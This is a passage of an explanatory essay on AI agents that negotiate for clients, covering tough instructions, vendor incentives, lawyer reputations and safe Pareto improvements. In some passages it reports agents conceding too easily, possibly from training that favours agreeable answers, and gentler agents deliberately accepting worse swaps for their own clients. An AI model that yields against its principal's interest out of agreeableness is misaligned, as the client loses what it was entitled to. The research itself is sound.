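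Toughness was effective against the language models. Most of them earned least against simulated counterparts that bargained hard and sent pressuring messages. Because the test changed the offers and the messages together, it can't show which of the two lowered the models' earnings.

The models also made poor use of what they learned about a counterpart. Each earned less, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus, when the counterpart's messages gave honest clues to its attitude than when they gave none. Friendly messages led them to concede too much. A language model may therefore recognise a stubborn agent and still not make the best reply, so the stubborn agent could do better or worse than the theory predicts.

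### An instruction that did change the split

One instruction had a very large effect in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiments, which covered 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, while rational agents would have needed 1.25 on average.

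Both agents' instructions included how patient each side was. A deal worth $100 now would be worth $90 if agreed one round later to a side with a patience of 0.9, and $40 to a side with a patience of 0.4.

A standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows why such a number matters. An agent should accept an offer if it is at least as good as waiting a round and making its own. Write b for the buyer's patience and s for the seller's. When both know how much there is to divide and the buyer makes the first offer, the buyer's share is:

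(1 − s) / (1 − b × s)

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% |

An impatient buyer accepts very little, because waiting would cost it more than half of whatever it could win.

The language models didn't follow the theory exactly, but the patience settings still accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu's design could explain. Capability, the level of demand and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%.

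A client can choose this setting freely, so a factory that needs parts by Monday can tell its agent to bargain as though it could wait for months. This is a form of strategic delegation. Liang and Xu found that the best setting varied with the agent's role and with the model, so the highest number isn't always best.

The patience setting differs from an instruction to be aggressive in two ways that matter to the theory. It is a number with a definite effect on which offers are worth accepting, and the counterpart knew that number by design, so observability was 1. In a real market, the factory's supplier would have no reason to believe a claim of endless patience. Liang and Xu leave the case of hidden patience to later research.

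Vendors can't be ranked simply by toughness, because a model can be tough as a buyer and soft as a seller, or the reverse. When both agents used a model from the same company, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI, 50% with Google and 70% with Alibaba. The 70% may be due as much to soft sellers as to tough buyers, since Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models.

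### Does a tough instruction make an agent stubborn?

An instruction such as "be aggressive" gives the agent no specific demand to be stubborn about. One Project Deal buyer told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and the words "at first" allow for concessions later.

The model may follow an instruction about manner closely without becoming any firmer. Another employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that spoke like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout the market. When it tried to buy the folding bike, the seller's agent asked for $75 and Rowan's agent offered $55. The seller's agent then suggested $65, halfway between the two, and Rowan's agent tearfully accepted.

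If aggressive instructions had made sellers' agents stubborn, the agents should have sold fewer of their items. Anthropic estimates that they sold slightly more, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest drop in sales.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest why a model might give way despite its instructions. Vendors train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to favour agreeable answers, so the trained model may concede too early. The paper's experiments, which used two models and 30 trials per condition, were not designed to test this hypothesis.

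Clients can make an agent tough more reliably by giving it a false limit. In TERMS-Bench, each model had a reservation value it was not supposed to cross, and even the least careful model committed a serious violation, such as crossing that value, in only about 2% of negotiations. An agent will probably keep to a false limit just as well, however polite its messages are.

A company can also enforce a limit outside the model. The older and smaller models in the supply-chain study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, so Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for such models. Albayaydh and Zhao tested software that checks an agent's messages against the rules of the negotiation before the counterpart receives them. Either safeguard could also make an agent tough. If the client enters a cost that is $600 too high, the profit check will block every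 deal with a true profit under $600, whatever the counterpart writes.

### Why the effects could grow

The weak results for tough instructions come largely from instructions that nobody had tried to perfect. Project Deal's participants gave theirs in a short interview. The entrants in the competition had five days to test their agents against others before the final round. Their agents all used the same model, but ranged from one that drove counterparts away to one that ranked near the top on almost every measure. A vendor has more time than either group and can also train the model on results, as Facebook did.

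Differences between clients may also matter more than Project Deal suggests. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote its instructions. By Liang and Xu's account, the agents' results reproduced and even amplified the differences between those people. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this. One possible reason is that Anthropic built the final instructions from interviews instead of having participants write them, which may have smoothed out some of the differences.

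If clients' traits affect the results, an agent's record partly reflects who uses it. An agent popular with experienced buyers would look better than an identical one popular with beginners. A tough product could therefore gain users if it happened to attract people who already knew how to bargain.

The counterparts could also change. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market of buying and selling agents, found that agents tended to take the first offer they received. Against such a counterpart, a vendor can earn more for its clients just by opening with a higher demand, without its own agent having to refuse any offers. That gain would shrink once other vendors taught their agents to compare offers. Refusing to concede would then start to matter, and so would the risk that negotiations would break down.

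The aggressive instructions in Project Deal were also private. A signed mandate that the counterpart could read might give the same instructions more effect.

These experiments all measured how agents did in a market set up for them. None let clients switch to the highest-earning agents and then ran the market again, so the experiments can't show whether a tough instruction would gain or lose value as more agents received it.

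## When would a vendor gain from agents that concede?

A client with a tough agent doesn't bear the losses that toughness causes the other side, but the vendor may have to care about them, because the other side may also be its client. If a vendor's agents often negotiate with each other, toughness that benefits each client individually makes its clients poorer as a group.

### When a vendor's agents meet each other

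Suppose that a share m of the counterparts a vendor's clients face also use that vendor. Take the earlier toughness model, with a surplus of $0 to $4,000 per car sale and no extra cost for a breakdown. The vendor gives all its agents the same toughness t, and rival vendors choose T. Its clients earn on average:

m × (earnings of t against t) + (1 − m) × (earnings of t against T)

Against a rival's agent, extra toughness wins a bigger share of each completed sale. Against another of the vendor's own agents, one client's bigger share is the other's smaller share, so the only net effect is lost sales. With toughness as a fraction of the largest surplus, the average is highest when:

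(1 − m) × (1 − 3t − T) = 4mt

If the rivals are equally large and reason the same way, then T = t and the solution is t = (1 − m)/4. When m is 0.5, toughness is 1/8, half of what it was when each client chose alone.

| Vendors of equal size | m | Toughness of each agent | Negotiations that break down | Average earnings per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 0 | $1,000 | 50% | $750 |
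| Ten | 0.1 | $900 | 45% | $798 |
| Four | 0.25 | $750 | 38% | $859 |
| Two | 0.5 | $500 | 25% | $938 |
| One | 1 | $0 | 0% | $1,000 |

The share m can be zero even for a vendor with a large market share. CarEdge bargains only for car buyers, so its agents would never meet each other even if every buyer in America subscribed. Only a vendor with clients on both sides, such as a maker of general-purpose assistants, would gain from this kind of restraint.

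A vendor's incentives also depend on how it charges. A vendor that takes a percentage of every client's gain earns more when the total gain is larger, so it shares its clients' interest in fewer breakdowns. A vendor that sells upgrades may not share that interest. In Project Deal, where Anthropic supplied every agent, sales from an Opus seller to a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The items differed, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of the upgrade's value. But a vendor in that position could charge sellers for an advantage that comes partly at its other clients' expense.

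### Why a restrained vendor can lose users

A large vendor's restraint also helps its rivals. Suppose one vendor has half the market and many tiny vendors share the rest. If each chooses what is best for its own clients, the large vendor's toughness is $417 and the small vendors' is $1,083. The large vendor's clients earn $804 per negotiation, which is more than the $750 they would earn in a market of only small vendors but less than the $887 that the small vendors' clients earn. Clients who compare results will therefore leave the large vendor, and it will have less reason for restraint as its market share falls.

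Clients can also undo the restraint themselves. In the market with two equal vendors, every agent has a toughness of $500 and every client earns $938. A client that rewrites its agent's instructions to raise the toughness to $1,167 earns $1,021, which is $83 more per negotiation, and its counterpart loses $306.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out when restraint survives this kind of competition. They asked which preferences would spread if success depended on real payoffs and nobody could see anyone else's preferences. Preferences in their model range from maximising only one's own payoff to doing whatever would be best if everyone did the same. The stable preference mixes these two goals, and the weight on the second equals the degree to which people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance.

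Their result can be applied to whoever sets an agent's toughness, with the toughness still visible to the counterpart. Someone who picks the toughness that would be best if everyone picked it will choose zero. If σ is the extra tendency of like to meet like, the stable toughness is (1 − σ)/4, the same formula as before with σ in place of m.

But σ can be zero even when m is large. If agents meet at random, a rival's clients face the large vendor's gentle agents as often as its own clients do, so the rival's clients get the same benefit without showing restraint. Restraint survives only if gentle agents meet each other more often than they would by chance.

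*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair the result. It also shows that the result fails if people can randomise, because any stable preference then leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The dispute doesn't affect the car example, where an altruist who gives the other side's payoff a weight of σ would also choose a toughness of (1 − σ)/4.

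A vendor could instead make its agents gentle only with each other. Suppose they drop all toughness when they recognise another of the vendor's agents and otherwise keep it at $1,000. With half the market, the vendor's clients earn an average of $875, while a small rival's clients earn $750. The larger vendor now has an advantage, which grows with every client that joins it. The drawback is that the market would tend towards a single vendor that bargains for both sides of most deals.

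### Lawyers known for cooperating

Lawyers also negotiate with each other repeatedly on behalf of clients who will probably never meet again. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, argued that this repeated contact can let clients cooperate when they couldn't alone.

In their example, two people dispute $100 in court. Each can disclose all the relevant information or hide the unfavourable part, which forces the other side to spend $15 to uncover some of it. One side's result is:

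| | Other side discloses | Other side hides |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses | $50 | $15 |
| Hides | $70 | $35 |

Each side gets more by hiding, whatever the other side does, so both hide and each gets $35 instead of the $50 they would get if both disclosed. Suppose some lawyers are known to disclose. A client can hire one, see whom the other side has hired, and switch to an aggressive lawyer (a "gladiator", in Gilson and Mnookin's term) if the other side has chosen one. Hiring the cooperative lawyer first therefore carries no risk. If both clients hire cooperative lawyers, they each get $50.

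The argument needs several conditions:

- Each client reveals its choice of lawyer before the dispute begins.
- A client can switch cheaply at that point.
- Switching later is expensive.
- The opposing lawyer can tell when a supposedly cooperative lawyer cheats.
- The lawyer's reputation is worth more than a client would pay for cheating.

In the example, a client gains $20 by hiding information from someone who discloses, so the lawyer must stand to lose more than $20 in future fees. The opposing lawyer only has to notice the cheating and tell colleagues, not prove it in court.

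Gilson and Mnookin found signs of such a market among divorce lawyers in Northern California. Members of a specialist association readily told them which colleagues were cooperative and which were gladiators. Several cooperative lawyers turned away clients who wanted a fight, and said that more than half of their income came from cases against another member. The evidence is thin, since it comes from in-depth interviews with only five members and informal talks with 20 specialists. Schneider's later survey also found family lawyers more adversarial than other lawyers.

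Still, these lawyers meet each other far more often than they would by chance, which is necessary for restraint to succeed. In the car example, a few agents with no toughness would earn more than the tough majority if more than 43% of their negotiations were with each other.

Ashenfelter and colleagues saw lawyers as the cause of a prisoner's dilemma, while Gilson and Mnookin saw them as a way out of one. Both accounts can hold because they concern different kinds of dispute. In the wage disputes that Ashenfelter and colleagues studied, the parties could do without lawyers, so cooperation meant not hiring one. Gilson and Mnookin considered disputes in which both sides must have a lawyer.

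### Could an AI vendor have such a reputation?

In some ways, a vendor is better placed than a lawyer to resist a client's demands. A lawyer close to retirement has little future income to protect, but a company may last much longer. A lawyer may also give in to a client who provides most of their income. Gilson and Mnookin cite an auditor that failed to uncover a massive fraud at an insurance company whose fees made up more than 40% of the auditor's revenue. CarEdge could easily afford to lose a user who wanted it to break its own rules, but a vendor with a few dozen corporate clients would find it harder to lose one.

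The hardest condition for software to meet is that switching agents later must be expensive. A client who fires a lawyer halfway through a case has to pay a new one to learn the case, but a client using a software agent can give another agent the whole conversation in seconds, or just edit the current agent's instructions. Choosing a cooperative agent therefore commits the client to very little unless something prevents these changes, such as a signed mandate that the client can't alter during the talks.

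Cheating is also hard to recognise in negotiations over price. An agent that refuses $9,000 for the car may be acting tough, or its client may have a better offer. Gilson and Mnookin describe how this uncertainty can ruin a policy of cooperating until the other side cheats. One side mistakes an innocent move for cheating and retaliates, the other side retaliates too, and the conflict continues although neither wanted it. A reputation for answering truthfully would be easier to check than a reputation for making reasonable demands, because many false answers come to light after the deal.

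### Deals with several issues

Truthful answers are especially valuable when the two sides care about different things. Divorcing parents, for example, may value the house and the savings differently, and both want their child to do well.

Suppose a retailer and a supplier have to settle a delivery date and a payment date. Getting its preferred delivery date is worth $900 to the retailer and $300 to the supplier. For the payment date, the values are reversed. They can also compromise on either date.

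| Deal | Retailer gains | Supplier gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meet halfway on both dates | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| The retailer gets 60% of what it wants on each date | $720 | $480 | $1,200 |
| Each side gets its way on the date it cares about most | $900 | $900 | $1,800 |
| The retailer gets its way on delivery and 40% of what it wants on payment | $1,020 | $540 | $1,560 |

An agent that insists on 60% of every issue gets the retailer $720, even if the supplier always gives way. That is less than the $900 available from a simple trade. In the last row, the retailer drives a harder bargain overall, yet both sides do better than when it insisted on 60% of each issue. Rigid demands on each issue therefore destroy value, which an agent can avoid by demanding a certain total gain instead. HardHeaded used this difference to choose which package to offer.

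To find the trade, the agents must learn what each side cares about, but revealing this is risky. If the retailer admits that delivery matters most, the supplier could demand its own way on payment and 60% of what it wants on delivery. The retailer would then get only $360, so it has a reason to hide its priorities, as in the dispute over $100. A vendor whose agents tell each other the truth could offer each client $900 instead of $600. Its agents could concede a lot on one issue and still earn more for their clients than stubborn agents.

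### Making a deadlock less harmful

The remaining approach leaves demands alone and changes what happens when they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the rules that leaves every side at least as well off as before, however the agents would have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce it with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or give it up:

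- If one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0.
- If neither does, each gets 1.
- If both do, they fight a war and each gets −3.

The representatives could leave their armies at home, and a clash of demands would then be harmless, giving each country 1. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both representatives arm. The parliaments can avoid war in four steps:

1. Each tells its representative not to raise an army.
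2. Each also tells its representative to treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as war, at −3 instead of 1.
3. Each makes these instructions conditional on the other parliament giving the same ones.
4. The representatives now face a choice with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands as before.

A harmless clash now replaces every war that would have happened. Nothing else changes, and neither parliament has to predict what the representatives will do or agree on a fair division. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium of this game, a country's average result rises from 0.75 to 1.

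The fourth step is an assumption about the representatives. A language model told to pretend that a harmless outcome is a disaster may not behave as it would in a real disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, says current models mostly reason poorly about such schemes in its informal experience.

Renegotiation applies the same idea to failed deals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies it for programs that can respond to each other's code. If the programs' original demands are incompatible, both move to an outcome that is better for each. In the used-car sale, the incompatible mandates at $8,500 and $9,500 could both contain a clause that sets a price between those limits after a deadlock. Each client would then gain at least $500 instead of nothing.

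### Does a softer landing invite tougher agents?

Vendors would know about the clause when they built their agents. If a deadlock does less harm, toughness is less risky, so the clause would favour tough agents, just as a low breakdown cost c did earlier.

The toughness model can show the size of the effect. Suppose a fallback rule recovers half of the surplus that failed negotiations would have lost, and splits it evenly. If toughness stayed at $1,000, average earnings would rise from $750 to $875. But toughness would rise to $1,333, and two thirds of negotiations would end in the fallback. Average earnings would then fall to $778, so more than three quarters of the improvement would disappear.

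The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this as a moral hazard, like careless driving by people with good insurance. It proposes that each side accept the fallback only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without it. This condition is hard to meet because someone has to establish what an agent would have demanded without the fallback. It is harder still in a market, where clients may stop using agents whose original demands were modest.

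Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, offer a cleverer arrangement in which the two sides sell an outside firm the right to whatever a deadlock would have destroyed. If their agents deadlock, the clients make the deal anyway but give the gains to the firm. The clients therefore lose as much from a deadlock as they would without the arrangement, so the fallback doesn't reward toughness.

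In the car market with a toughness of $1,000, breakdowns destroy $500 of surplus per negotiation on average. A firm that expected this could pay each client $250 in advance, which would raise the client's average earnings from $750 to $1,000. The payment must not depend on how tough the client's own agent is, because paying more to clients with tougher agents in expectation of more deadlocks would bring back the moral hazard. Someone would also have to measure the surplus in each failed deal, which is difficult when both sides keep their reservation values private.

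Two sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several types of improvement on randomly generated games and found that letting the players pay each other made improvements available more often. But it also tended to make choosing between them harder, because payments gave the players something new to bargain over.

### Duties, certificates and platform rules

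Human agents are bound by rules as well as reputation. According to Realtid, Anthropic's report on Project Swap notes that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The report suggests that AI agents may need similar certification, as well as a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

Such rules would protect clients from incompetent or disloyal agents, but they wouldn't necessarily make agents less tough, and a duty to seek the best price could make them tougher. In the market with two vendors, a client could complain that the vendor's restraint had cost $83 per negotiation.

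Duties of honesty fit more easily with loyalty to a client. The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation* argues that "cooperation is not capitulation" and that lawyers can be open with each other about information while still representing their clients zealously. An equivalent duty for a negotiation agent might forbid false statements about deadlines or rival offers but leave its client free to ask for a high price.

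A marketplace that hosts both sides of every deal has more reason to limit breakdowns than any vendor in it. It could create some of the conditions in Gilson and Mnookin's argument by making clients register an agent before the talks and freezing the agent's instructions until the talks end. It could also publish each agent's failed negotiations, or pair agents that accept a code of conduct with others that do.

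The marketplace wouldn't always have to predict how agents would respond to its rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea of safe improvements to anyone who decides which game others will play. It shows that the rule-setter can sometimes prove one set of rules better than another without knowing which equilibrium the players will reach.

### The case that competition overrides all of this

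These arrangements are meant to expose, penalise or forbid toughness, but they don't remove the reward for being tougher than the other side, and clients and rival vendors have reasons to get around them.

The simplest way to exploit agents that concede is for a client to misstate its limit. If a vendor's agents concede readily to each other and trust the limits that clients enter, a seller who enters a minimum $1,000 above the real one earns $1,313 per negotiation instead of $1,000. The agent has followed every rule and has not knowingly lied, and the vendor can't easily find out what the seller would really have accepted. This works better the more the vendor's agents trust one another. If all clients do it, they each go back to earning $750, even though the vendor is cooperative and has a clean certificate.

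The history of American litigation also suggests that reputations for cooperation are fragile. Gilson and Mnookin give two reasons why commercial lawyers seemed to have become more aggressive. First, one side in some disputes had no incentive to cooperate. In New York during the 1970s, for example, courts added at most 6% interest a year to what a losing defendant owed. Market rates were 10.5% at the end of 1974 and 21.5% at the end of 1980, so a debtor could profit from delay. Second, the profession had grown too large for lawyers to know each other. The number of firms with more than 50 lawyers rose from 38 in the late 1950s to 508 by 1985.

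A global market of software agents would be larger and more anonymous still. Clients may not want restraint in any case. In 1987, the chairman of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell answered complaints about its conduct by saying that "clients like a law firm that's aggressive". Marcus (2013), in *Cooperation and Litigation*, thought American litigators might be more adversarial than ever, despite years of complaints about their behaviour.

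Certification would help only if counterparts refused to deal with uncertified agents. A supplier that needs an order might deal with them anyway, and a certified vendor whose clients keep losing to uncertified rivals has a reason to lobby for a weaker standard. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that one side can sometimes make a safe Pareto improvement by changing only its own representative's instructions. But the parliaments' scheme and the clause for deadlocks need both sides' consent, so a client that expects to win most confrontations can refuse or hold out for a version that favours it.

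The best evidence against this pessimism is that ruthless agents gained so little in Project Swap. Half of the 201 participants' agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to try to get everyone, not just their own client, a book they liked. Realtid reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, the gentler agents sometimes deliberately accepted worse swaps so that everyone got a book. A vendor could apparently offer considerate agents that do slightly worse for its clients, and more than make up the difference with a better model.

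But a rival with an equally good model could offer the extra 0.02 too. A single client would hardly notice such a small difference, but a large vendor could measure it in a test and advertise the result.
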